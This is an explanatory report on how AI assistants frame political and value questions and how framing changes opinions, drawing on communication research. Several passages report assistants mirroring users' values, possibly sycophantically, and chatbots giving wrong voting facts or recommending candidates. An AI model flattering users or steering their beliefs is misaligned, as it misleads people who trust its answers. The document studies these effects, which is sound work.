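# Value-laden framing by AI assistants and its influence on users' beliefs

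## What value-laden framing is and how an assistant comes to do it

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions in ordinary language. Many of these questions are about politics or how to live, and can be answered accurately in more than one way. Value-laden framing occurs when the assistant presents such an issue mainly in terms of one value, such as security, fairness or freedom. Even if every sentence of the answer is true, the choice of value could influence what the user thinks. Scholars of political communication have studied this kind of influence in news reports and speeches for decades, and research on assistants borrows most of its concepts from their work.

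### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks whether their city should install more street cameras. The assistant has four facts to work with, all invented for this example: 200 new cameras would cost $1.5 million a year; on streets that already have cameras, car thefts fell by 15% in the first year; assaults on those streets did not change; and the police keep recordings for 30 days. The assistant could write about safety:

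> Car thefts fell by 15% in the first year on the streets where the city already has cameras, but assaults did not change. If 200 more safety cameras did the same elsewhere, fewer residents would come out in the morning to find their car gone. The cameras would cost $1.5 million a year, and the police would keep recordings for 30 days. The city has to decide how much it will do to keep people safe.

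It could write about privacy:

> The police would keep recordings from 200 more surveillance cameras for 30 days, long enough to look up which of the streets with cameras a resident had walked down in the past month. Where the city already has cameras, car thefts fell by 15% in the first year and assaults did not change. The new cameras would cost $1.5 million a year. The city has to decide how closely it may watch people who have done nothing wrong.

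Or it could write about public cost:

> Two hundred more cameras would cost $1.5 million a year, which the city could not spend on street lighting or road repairs. In areas where the city already pays for cameras, car thefts fell by 15% in the first year and assaults did not change. The police would keep recordings for 30 days. The city has to decide whether taxpayers would get enough for their money.

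| What changes | Safety | Privacy | Public cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening fact | Fewer car thefts | 30 days of recordings | $1.5 million a year |
| Word choice | "safety cameras" | "surveillance cameras" | "pays for cameras" |
| Consequence named | Fewer stolen cars | A record of where residents walk | Less money for lighting and roads |
| Closing value | Keeping people safe | Freedom from being watched | Careful use of public money |

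All three answers include all four facts, with the same figures. A fact-checker would find no errors in them, and none tells the user whether to support the cameras.

### Kinds of frame

A value is a broad goal or principle, such as security, equality or freedom, by which people judge policies and actions. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) noted that scholars had used "frame" in two senses. A frame in communication is a feature of what a speaker says or writes, like the order and wording of the camera answers. A frame in thought is a person's own sense of what matters in a situation. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication changes a frame in thought. A resident whose car was stolen last month may already see cameras as a safety matter,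 so reading the assistant's text is not enough to establish a framing effect.

Equivalency frames describe logically the same thing in different words. For example, "car thefts fell by 15%" is equivalent to "car thefts continued at 85% of their earlier level", and Druckman gives the example of 95% employment and 5% unemployment. The best-known pair comes from a problem about a disease outbreak, in which one group reads that 200 of 600 people "will be saved" and another reads that 400 "will die".

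An issue frame, which Druckman and many others call an emphasis frame, stresses one set of relevant considerations over another. Druckman's standard case is a Ku Klux Klan rally, which a speaker can present as a question of free speech or of public safety. These two considerations are not logically equivalent. A value frame is an issue frame that stresses a value. Many issue frames are not value frames. For example, a candidate who talks about the economy instead of foreign affairs changes the subject on which voters will judge, without necessarily appealing to any principle. The public-cost answer is a borderline case, because the price of the cameras is a plain consideration and the answer appeals to a value only when it turns, at the end, to what the city owes its taxpayers.

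A change of mind means something different under each kind of frame. Druckman argues that if people favour an economic programme when told it brings 95% employment, but oppose it when told it brings 5% unemployment, nobody can tell what they want, because the two descriptions don't differ in any relevant way. But someone who first supports the Klan's right to rally, and then decides that safety outweighs speech, has a reason for the change. Likewise, a user who turns against cameras after reading the privacy answer may have thought of something that matters to them.

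Real answers mix the two kinds of framing. "Safety camera" and "surveillance camera" name the same device, but each phrase also suggests a purpose, so the choice between them isn't purely equivalency framing. Druckman warns that wordings that seem equivalent often aren't. Americans favour more assistance for "poor people" and oppose it for "people on welfare", but many poor people are not on welfare, so the two questions may concern different groups.

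### Neighbours of framing

An assistant can also influence a user in ways other than framing, and studies often mix these with framing. If the safety answer had said that assaults fell by 15% as well as thefts, it would have contained false information. If it had ended by advising the city to buy the cameras, it would have stated a conclusion. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a news article on the 2026 US midterm elections, described chatbots that got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. Both problems are serious, but an assistant that stopped doing either could still frame every issue by the same value.

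New arguments are harder to separate from framing. If the privacy answer had mentioned that hackers once broke into another city's cameras, a reader might have changed their mind because of that fact rather than the emphasis on privacy. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) make this criticism of most framing research in their field in *The End of Framing as we Know it*. They argue that issue-frame studies commonly change what information the audience receives, whereas equivalency studies change only how the same information is presented. An effect in an issue-frame study may therefore occur simply because one message is more persuasive. They want scholars to stop using the word "framing" on its own and to distinguish strictly between equivalency framing and emphasis framing.

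The objection also applies to the camera example. The stolen car, the record of a resident's walks and the unrepaired road each appear in only one answer. All follow fairly directly from the shared facts, but a strict critic could count each as a small extra argument. A cleaner comparison would put all three consequences into all three answers and vary only the order, wording and closing value. Omissions raise the same difficulty, because an answer that drops the line about assaults contains no false sentence but leaves its reader knowing less than readers of the other answers. Restricting the term to equivalency frames, as Cacciatore and colleagues would prefer, would avoid the problem but exclude most disputes over cameras, guns or abortion, which are rarely about two descriptions of one fact. It seems better to keep the idea of an issue frame and to record, for each comparison, exactly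 which facts and arguments differ.

### Where an assistant's frame comes from

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then train it further towards behaviour they prefer. Either stage may lead the model to bring up some values more readily than others. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's 2025 study of conversations with its model Claude, gives the example of a parent who asks how to look after a new baby. The reply can stress caution and safety, or convenience and practicality. Anthropic trains Claude towards behaviours the company has chosen, but acknowledges that it cannot be certain the model will keep to them. The tendencies also vary with the task, so an assistant's habits on one topic are a poor guide to its habits on another. Claude brought up "healthy boundaries" disproportionately often in advice on romantic relationships, and "historical accuracy"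 when it analysed controversial historical events.

An operator, the company or institution that builds a product on somebody else's model, can ask for a particular frame in its standing instructions, which users usually do not see. A firm that sells security equipment might tell its assistant to emphasize customers' safety, and a civil-liberties group could give the same model the opposite instruction. Users of either website would get accurate facts about cameras, but they could not tell from the answer alone that an instruction had shaped it.

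The frame often comes from the user's question. "Would more cameras make my street safer?" is about safety, and an assistant that replied with an essay on privacy would be ignoring what the user wanted to know. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The assistant declined to tell him how to vote and offered to investigate candidates according to criteria he chose, an arrangement in which the user supplies much of the frame.

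The assistant may also mirror values it infers from other cues, such as something the user said ten messages earlier, even when the question itself is neutral. Anthropic found that when users expressed a value, Claude was disproportionately likely to express it back. It strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them by acknowledging them and adding another perspective in 6.6%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Such mirroring is sometimes appropriate, as when a friend responds to what someone cares about, and sometimes sycophantic, when the assistant tells users what they would like to hear. Anthropic could not distinguish the two from its results. The figures are also limited because the conversations date from February 2025 and mostly involved the now old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and because Claude itself labelled them. Johnson had noticed this mirroring on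 his own, and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser" when speaking to NPR.

In practice, assessors divide framing into default framing, which an assistant produces when nobody has asked it to take a side, and prompted framing, which a user, operator or researcher has instructed it to use. Framing in response to a loaded question still counts as default, because the user has not asked for a side. Anyone who reports an assistant's default framing therefore has to report how they worded the questions and what information the assistant already had about the person asking.

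### How this differs from a newspaper or a politician

An assistant frames an issue while answering a question the user chose to ask, whereas a politician's framing comes with a party label and a newspaper's reaches anyone who opens the paper. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes getting news from chatbots as more deliberate than getting it from social media, where people often come across it by accident. The assistant's answer also looks impartial. It has no byline, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it monitors bias to keep responses "politically neutral". Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. About a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so assistants also evaluate other people's framing.

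The Reuters Institute found that 4% of respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% from search engines. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news, so the share among those users must be somewhere near half.

An assistant can also adapt its answers during a conversation. Asking follow-up questions is the most common way people use chatbots for news, reported by 42% of users, and each question gives the assistant more information to adapt to. This is probably the clearest difference from older media. Newspapers have also long claimed impartiality, and readers have long picked papers that suit them, but an article does not change in response to the person reading it.

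Because one model answers very many people, a leaning too slight to notice in a single answer could recur in millions of them and push all those users the same way. Mirroring would instead move each user further in the direction they already leaned. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who studies the effects of AI on society, raised this second worry with NPR, saying that a user may come away "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". He added that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models, which makes biases hard for outsiders to identify.

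### How many people ask

The best recent US figures on chatbot use for election information come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, conducted between 12 and 18 October 2026, shortly before the midterms. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults, or roughly 20 million people, used chatbots for this purpose, although about half of adults use them for something. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the survey, puts the share at 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. It also reports that, of those who asked about the elections, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. These breakdowns by purpose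 are based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage points.

The 8% probably understates how many people meet AI-written political answers. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reported that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 planned to seek political information from chatbots, and a much larger group was likely to come across AI-written political information in Google's search results. The two polls do not conflict, because the 15% measures plans rather than use and covers registered voters rather than all adults. Someone who reads an AI summary above a list of links may not think of that as asking a chatbot.

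The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news in general rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford, which houses the institute. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette noted that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

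So only a minority of people still use chatbots for explicitly political purposes, but values enter many other conversations. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use a chatbot every day. When Anthropic took a sample of 700,000 conversations and removed those that were purely factual or otherwise unlikely to involve values, about 44% remained.

### What an assessor has to find out

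Someone who must judge a particular assistant has four questions to answer, and the order matters because each answer depends on the one before.

1. What does the assistant emphasise? This calls for a count of its value appeals, the passages that call on a value to support or oppose a conclusion, over many questions and many repetitions. One answer about cameras that closes on safety could be chance.

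2. Compared with what? Safety may come up often because the subject is crime. A high count means little until the assessor sets it beside a baseline text, such as an encyclopedia summary or a city's own briefing paper, and the choice of baseline is itself open to dispute.

3. With what effect? Users may read a slanted answer and think exactly what they thought before. They may also keep their verdict and change their grounds for it. Druckman cites research in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under two different frames, largely out of racial considerations under one and out of their own interests under the other. A survey that asked only whether they were for or against would have missed the difference.

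4. Is that effect legitimate? A user who reads the privacy answer and turns against cameras may have weighed a good reason that they had overlooked, or may have followed a cue without noticing it. Druckman lists several standards for calling such influence manipulation, among them that the person ends up acting against their own interests, or holding a preference that the best available information would not have produced. To apply either one, the assessor has to work out what the user would have thought otherwise.

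## How equivalency and issue frames change opinions

An assessor testing whether an assistant's framing changes users' attitudes needs to estimate beforehand how large a change to look for. If they overestimate it, they will recruit too few people, miss the effect and wrongly clear the assistant. Experiments on human readers since about 1980 give a starting estimate, although nearly all of them used questionnaires and news stories rather than chatbots. The most famous result concerns equivalency frames, but an assistant's value framing is mostly issue framing, and researchers still disagree about what issue-framing experiments measured. The effect sizes found for equivalency frames therefore don't apply directly to assistants.

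### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. Each student chose between two programmes, with the outcomes described to one group as lives saved and to the other as deaths.

| Group | Sure programme | Share choosing it | Risky programme | Share choosing it |
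| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Under the risky programme, an average of 1/3 × 600 = 200 people survive and 2/3 × 600 = 400 die, the same numbers as under the sure programme. Yet most students preferred the sure programme when they read about survivors and the risky one when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

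Tversky and Kahneman explained this reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or about 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of two thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The wording sets the reference point, since "saved" leads people to compare the outcome with everyone dying, and "die" leads them to compare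 it with everyone living. Tversky and Kahneman also proposed that people underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

Their article also gives examples closer to what an assistant might write. In one, from an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, a hypothetical vaccine cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when it was described as working half the time. An assistant that answers questions about vaccines or insurance has to choose between descriptions like these.

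### Whether the two wordings are equivalent

Critics have doubted that the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. The description of the sure programme covers only some of the 600 people, so readers must work out what happens to the rest. In everyday English, a number often means "at least": someone who says they have $20 may have $25. On that reading, the sure programme saves 200 people or more in the first group's version, while 400 or more die in the second group's. It would then be sensible to prefer the first and reject the second. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that many participants did read the numbers this way, and that the effect disappeared when he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400".

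Tversky and Kahneman had told their students to treat the figures as "exact scientific estimates", but that may not have ruled out the "at least" reading. Simmons and Nelson (in a 2013 post on their blog, Data Colada) and Chick, Reyna and Corbin (in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, 2016) later added the word "exactly" and still found the effect. Ambiguity probably explains part of the effect in some samples, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

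Sher and McKenzie (2006) made a different objection in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*. Speakers choose their words for reasons, and listeners know this. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was full. Similarly, an official who describes a programme by the lives it saves may be hinting that it is a good one. If readers respond to these hints, they are using real information, even though the alternative wording is logically equivalent.

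A user who reads in an assistant's answer that car thefts "continued at 85% of their earlier level" may infer that the assistant considers the fall disappointing. That inference would often be right if a human expert had written the sentence. But an assistant may have used the phrase because similar phrases were common in its training text, in which case the user has inferred a judgment that the wording wasn't meant to convey.

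Neither objection explains everything Tversky and Kahneman observed. In another problem, 150 people made two choices together: a sure gain of $240 or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and a sure loss of $750 or a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the pairs already combined, all of them picked the better one. This problem has no obvious hint or ambiguous number. People seem to have considered the choices one at a time, as the page presented them.

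The disease problem also replicates, but with a smaller effect than in the original study. Researchers usually express such effects as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The original shift, from 72% to 22%, converts to a d of about 1.2. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem in 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people and found a d of about 0.6. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, pooled 136 studies of many designs and found an average of about 0.3.

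Even 0.3 may overestimate how much an assistant's wording changes opinions on a familiar issue. Participants in these experiments had no opinion about the invented disease before reading about it, and the wording was their only information. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion or gun control has usually heard the issue described in several ways already.

### News of a Klan rally

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports the best-known test of an issue frame. Participants watched one of two local television stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which presented it either as a free speech issue or as a disruption of public order. Those who watched the free speech story said they would tolerate the Klan more. A second experiment, which delivered the news through a simulated electronic news service, gave the same result.

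In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) report a survey experiment on a similar question. They asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. When the question began "Given the importance of free speech", 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence". This difference of 40 percentage points is nearly as large as the one in the original disease problem. But people were answering an interviewer on the spot about an unnamed group, and the interviewer had just told them which consideration to use.

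Nelson and colleagues also tested how the stories influenced opinions. The frames changed how important participants considered public order, but not how readily the two concepts came to mind, which the researchers measured by how quickly people responded to related words. They concluded that a frame mainly influences which of their existing beliefs people give the most weight.

The evidence for that conclusion is stronger against the memory explanation than against the possibility that viewers learned something from the stories. Two television stories differ in their pictures and interviews as well as their emphasis, and footage of an angry crowd is evidence about how dangerous a rally is likely to be. People may also form an opinion first and justify it afterwards. A viewer who has turned against the rally has a reason to say that public order is important, even if concern for public order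 didn't change their opinion.

### Opinion as a weighted sum

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, set out the usual model of this process. A person's attitude is the sum of their evaluations of an issue on each consideration, each multiplied by the weight they give that consideration:

attitude = (evaluation₁ × weight₁) + (evaluation₂ × weight₂) + …

Suppose someone rates the effect of allowing the rally at +3 for free speech and −2 for safety. The weights on these two ratings add up to 1, and a positive weighted total means the person supports the rally.

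| Weight on free speech | Weight on safety | Calculation | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 − 0.6 | +1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 − 1.4 | −0.5 |

The person's beliefs about the rally are the same in every row. They switch from support to opposition when the weight on free speech falls below 0.4, the point where the two sides cancel (1.2 − 1.2). Someone who sees no danger in the rally, and so scores safety at 0, cannot come to oppose it through reweighting alone. In this model, framing most affects people who already see considerations on both sides.

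In the model, the size of a framing effect also depends on the baseline. The free speech and safety rows differ by 2 points, but each differs from equal weights by only 1 point. An experiment that compares two opposing frames, as the rally experiment did, may therefore find an effect about twice as large as one that compares either frame with a neutral text. An assessor who compares an assistant's answer with an encyclopedia summary should expect an effect closer to the smaller one.

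There are two rival accounts of how a frame changes the sum. In the accessibility account, a consideration gains weight because it comes to mind easily, perhaps only because the person has just read about it, and not because they judge that it deserves more weight. The effect should then fade as other things come to mind. In the belief-content account, the weights stay the same and the evaluations change. Suppose the public order story persuades our viewer that rallies are more dangerous than they had thought, so their evaluation of safety drops from −2 to −4. With equal weights, the total is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, the same total that the safety frame produced by changing the weights.

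To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask people separately how likely they think violence is and how much it should matter. *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech* shows one way to do this. Participants read about a speech that sharply criticised US foreign policy, in versions that varied how elites framed it, the speaker's apparent ethnicity and what the speech contained. The researchers asked about tolerance, the speaker's motives and the likely consequences of the speech, so they could look for changes in beliefs as well as in tolerance.

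Researchers who have measured both routes have tended to find both. Lecheler and de Vreese (2012), in *News Framing and Public Opinion*, found that news frames worked partly by changing how important people considered certain beliefs and partly by changing the beliefs themselves. A chatbot's answer usually contains a good deal of information, so it would be surprising if it worked only by changing what users consider important.

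### The average over 138 experiments

Amsalem and Zoizner's *Real, but Limited* (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. The results depended heavily on what the experimenters measured and on whether participants encountered one frame or several.

| Outcome or setting | Size of the framing effect |
| --- | --- |
| Political attitudes | Medium |
| Emotions | Medium |
| Behaviour | Negligible |
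| Studies with competing frames | Small |

By the usual convention, set by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. When two groups read opposing frames, a random person from the group that read the supportive frame will be more supportive than a random person from the other group about 64% of the time if d is 0.5, and about 56% of the time if d is 0.2. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Smaller effects also take more people to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, an assessor needs about 64 people per group for a d of 0.5 and nearly 400 for a d of 0.2.

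The result for behaviour is a reason not to treat a shift in survey answers as a shift in votes. A user who reads the privacy answer may support street cameras slightly less and still act no differently at the next city election. But an assistant sometimes takes part in the behaviour itself, for instance by helping someone draft a letter to the council, and survey experiments on framing seldom involve this kind of help.

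The average also hides a lot of variation, because the 138 experiments cover different issues, audiences and kinds of frame. Amsalem and Zoizner describe the earlier literature as mixed. Published experiments may also overstate effects, because journals have long preferred positive results. When Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem in large samples, the effect was about half its original size, and there is no particular reason to think the effects of issue frames would shrink less.

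### Who is speaking, and who answers back

Whether a frame changes people's opinions depends on its source. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, Druckman (2001) tested this by attributing the same kinds of frame to sources of very different standing. Participants read a statement about government assistance to the poor attributed either to Colin Powell, the retired general who became secretary of state, or to Jerry Springer, a talk-show host. For frames about a Klan rally, the sources were the *New York Times* and the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. The frames changed opinions when they came from Powell or the *Times*, but had no detectable effect when they came from Springer or the *Enquirer*. Druckman took this to mean that people use frames as guidance and seek that guidance from sources they think are worth listening to.

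Credibility partly depends on the reader. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, examined whether a frame is more effective when its source and reader share an identity. They concluded that identity matching was an important factor, although their experiment with competing frames gave mixed support for their hypotheses. Sharing an identity with the reader is different from appealing to values the reader already holds, and a message can do one without the other.

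Competition between frames is probably the most important limit on framing effects in ordinary politics. When Sniderman and Theriault gave people both sides of an issue instead of one, they tended to choose the position that fitted their own general principles. In the weighting model, one frame pulls the weight on free speech towards 0.7 and the other towards 0.3, so the person ends up near where they would have been without either frame. Sniderman and Theriault argued that single-frame experiments had given too bleak a picture of citizens, because real political debate nearly always has another side.

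Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) found that competing frames don't always cancel out. The researchers first had people rate how strong various frames seemed, then showed participants different combinations of strong and weak frames about urban growth and a hate group's rally. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to balance each other. A strong frame beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often, and a weak frame could sometimes push people away from the side it supported. An assistant that writes three good paragraphs for one view and then one feeble sentence for the other therefore gives its user little protection against the framing, and may even make the first view look better.

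Conversation can also expose people to competing frames. In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) had participants read an article that presented campaign finance reform in terms of either free speech or special interests, then put some of them into discussion groups. The frames still affected people who talked only with others who had read the same article, but talking with people who had read the opposite article eliminated the effect.

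### How long the effect lasts

Most framing experiments measure attitudes within minutes, so they provide little evidence of what people think a week later. Druckman and Nelson went back to their participants after about ten days and found that the effects had faded. In *Getting Real*, Lecheler and de Vreese (2011) had participants read a news story and answer questions immediately or after a day, a week or two weeks. Some of the effect remained after two weeks. It was most persistent among people with a moderate knowledge of politics, possibly because those who knew little lacked the background to understand the frame well and those who knew a lot already had settled views.

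The time between opposing frames also affects their influence. Chong and Druckman (2010), in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, showed participants opposing frames some days apart. Many were swayed mainly by the frame they read last, because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. People who formed an opinion while reading, rather than reconstructing one from memory when asked, were more likely to keep their first view. So opposing messages that cancel out when read together may not do so when read weeks apart.

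These studies used different issues and delays, so it is hard to estimate a half-life from them. They suggest that an assessor should measure attitudes at least twice, the second time a week or more after the conversation.

### Emphasis or argument

Cacciatore and colleagues object that issue frames change what the audience learns. This objection applies to much of this evidence and has experimental support. In the working paper *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, Leeper and Slothuus (2015) separated the information in a message from its emphasis on one consideration. People changed their opinions mainly in response to the information. If that is generally right, a large part of the medium-sized effect on attitudes in the 138 experiments is ordinary persuasion by argument, and emphasis alone has a considerably smaller effect.

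Defenders of issue framing can fairly reply that in real politics nobody emphasises free speech without saying something about it, and that a news story that devoted all its time to one value while containing the same arguments as its rival would be strange. Sniderman and Theriault's short opening phrases also come close to pure emphasis, and they moved answers by 40 points. But the phrase "Given the risk of violence" does tell people that there is a risk, so even this example isn't purely emphasis. The dispute seems to be partly about which effect to call "framing" and partly about how much opinion would actually move if every fact and argument stayed the same.

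An assessor needs to know how much of a change in opinion comes from the framing rather than the arguments, because the remedies might differ. If users change their minds because an assistant mentioned a good argument that a baseline text left out, the remedy might be to add the missing arguments on the other side. If the order of the arguments or the closing sentence changed their minds, adding arguments might not help. Experiments with assistants can hold the arguments fixed more easily than experiments with television news could, because a model can rewrite the same list of points to emphasize different values.

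### One assistant and no opposing frame

A person who asks one chatbot one question is in roughly the same position as participants in the single-frame experiments. They don't hear competing frames from a rival politician or a mixed discussion group, so competition does little to limit the effect of framing unless the assistant presents the other side or the user asks for it. Many assistants do present several views on contested questions, but Chong and Druckman's results suggest that including a second view matters less than whether it is as strong as the first.

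Users have often already heard competing frames elsewhere. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments*, Druckman and Leeper (2012) pointed out that people who have already met a frame outside the laboratory may show no further response to it in an experiment. Most adults have heard the main value appeals on abortion or immigration many times. But a chatbot's answer may be the first description a user reads of a local zoning rule or a new medical technology, so single-frame effects should be larger on such topics.

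Doubts about source credibility probably limit an assistant's influence less than a politician's. A chatbot has no party label to put off supporters of the other party, and people who choose to ask it presumably value its answer. But trust varies, and Druckman's experiments imply that users who consider the assistant unreliable should hardly change their opinions. An average across all users could therefore hide a substantial effect among those who trust it most.

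The effect of a single answer still fades with time, but that offers little protection when the user acts at once, like the West Virginia voter who went through his ballot with ChatGPT. A person who returns to the same assistant every day may also meet the same emphasis again before the first effect has worn off. Experiments with one news story cannot show whether repetition strengthens the effect or users get used to it.

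This evidence gives a rough prior for the effect of a single answer on a political issue. If two answers use opposing value frames and different arguments, and attitudes are measured straight afterwards, a d between 0.2 and 0.5 would be unsurprising. If the facts and arguments are held constant, Leeper and Slothuus's criticism makes 0 to 0.2 more plausible, and comparing one answer with a neutral baseline might halve that. Detecting a d of 0.1 requires about 1,600 people in each group, far more than the 155 who read about deaths in the disease problem.

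## Framing by values and who responds to it

An average effect of d = 0.2 can mean that every reader's opinion changed a little, or that some readers' opinions changed a lot and the rest ignored the frame. Experiments on value frames mostly suggest the second, because readers already have values of their own. Some of these experiments also found that a frame changed what people thought about without changing their average opinion. An assessor who compares only the average opinions of two groups of users would miss both results.

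### Absorbing a frame or judging it

Brewer (2001), in *Value Words and Lizard Brains*, compared two accounts of how people process a value frame. In the "passive receiver" account, people absorb the frame automatically, without critical thought, while in the "thoughtful receiver" account, its effect depends on how they respond to it. Brewer tested these accounts with opposing messages about welfare reform in the US. The message that reform was "tough love" influenced only people it did not anger, and the message that reform was "cruel and inhumane" influenced only people who judged the message strong.

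Brewer concluded that the results better fit the account in which people think carefully about value words. But an experimenter can randomly assign only the messages, not the anger people feel. The people angered by "tough love" probably already hated the reform and would have been hard to persuade anyway. The experiment is good evidence that value words don't persuade everyone, but weaker evidence that the people who were persuaded had thought carefully.

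In a second experiment, published in 2002, Brewer studied the language people used to explain their views on gay rights. People who had read an equality frame or a morality frame were more likely to explain their views in terms of the value in that frame. But some used that value to argue against the frame. For example, someone who has just read that gay rights are a moral question can reply that it is immoral to treat people worse because of whom they love. The morality frame also interfered with the influence of the equality frame. An assessor therefore cannot assume that users who repeat an assistant's value words agree with it.

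### Narrower thinking, same opinion

School vouchers let parents spend public money on private school fees. Both sides of the debate can appeal to equality. Supporters can argue that poor families would get a choice that rich families already have, and opponents that the money would leave the schools most poor children attend. Brewer and Gross (2005) gave people messages of both kinds and asked them to write down their thoughts. The messages made people mention equality more often and write down fewer thoughts overall. Yet the rival messages did not produce significantly different attitudes to vouchers, as Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues (2015) point out in *Value Poaching*.

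A frame can therefore narrow people's thinking without changing the average opinion. A user who thinks only about equality may reach the same verdict as one who also considers cost, school quality and religion, but for fewer reasons. Alternatively, people may have stopped writing sooner because the message gave them a satisfactory reason. An assessor who wants to measure narrowing should count the different considerations a user mentions rather than measure the length of the answer, which partly reflects effort.

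*Effects of News Frames and Schemas on Individuals' Issue Interpretations and Attitudes* (Shen, 2004) also found that framing changed readers' thoughts more than their opinions. Shen had 193 students read a news article about federal funding for stem cell research. Every version had the same two core paragraphs, with background and opposing views, but the headline, introduction and conclusion stressed either ethical questions or medical benefits. Readers of the ethical version listed 1.54 ethical thoughts on average, compared with 0.41 among readers of the benefit version. Benefit-version readers listed 2.00 thoughts about medical benefits, compared with 0.42 among the others. Support for funding differed much less, at 4.32 and 4.68 on a seven-point scale.

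Dividing these differences by the variation Shen reports within groups gives an effect size (d) of about 0.9 for ethical thoughts, 1.3 for benefit thoughts and only 0.25 for support. Some of those thoughts presumably just repeated the article, which the students had finished a minute earlier. The same students also read about oil drilling in the Arctic, framed by its economic or environmental consequences, and that framing had an effect of about 0.8 on support. These results give no sign that a value appeal is especially powerful, though one pair of issues can't establish that consequences persuade better than values.

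### Readers whose values fit the frame

Value match means that a message appeals to a value its reader holds. Shen had surveyed the students a week earlier on whether they saw stem cell research more as a moral problem or as a source of cures, and split them into two groups at the median.

| Measure | Ethics-minded readers (75) | Benefit-minded readers (118) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical thoughts after the ethical article | 2.66 | 0.85 |
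| Benefit thoughts after the benefit article | 1.11 | 2.59 |
| Support for funding after the ethical article | 2.95 | 5.16 |
| Support for funding after the benefit article | 3.84 | 5.23 |

Readers listed two to three times as many thoughts in line with the frame when it fitted their existing view. Ethics-minded readers' support for funding differed by 0.89 points between the two articles, while benefit-minded readers' support hardly differed. Shen concluded that frames work better when they match readers' existing views. But there was no neutral article, so the ethical article may have lowered ethics-minded readers' support, or the benefit article may have raised it despite not matching their view. The difference between the two groups' responses also fell just short of significance until Shen controlled for background variables such as ideology. In addition, the question about stem cells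 that readers answered a week earlier was close to asking directly for the opinion the study set out to measure.

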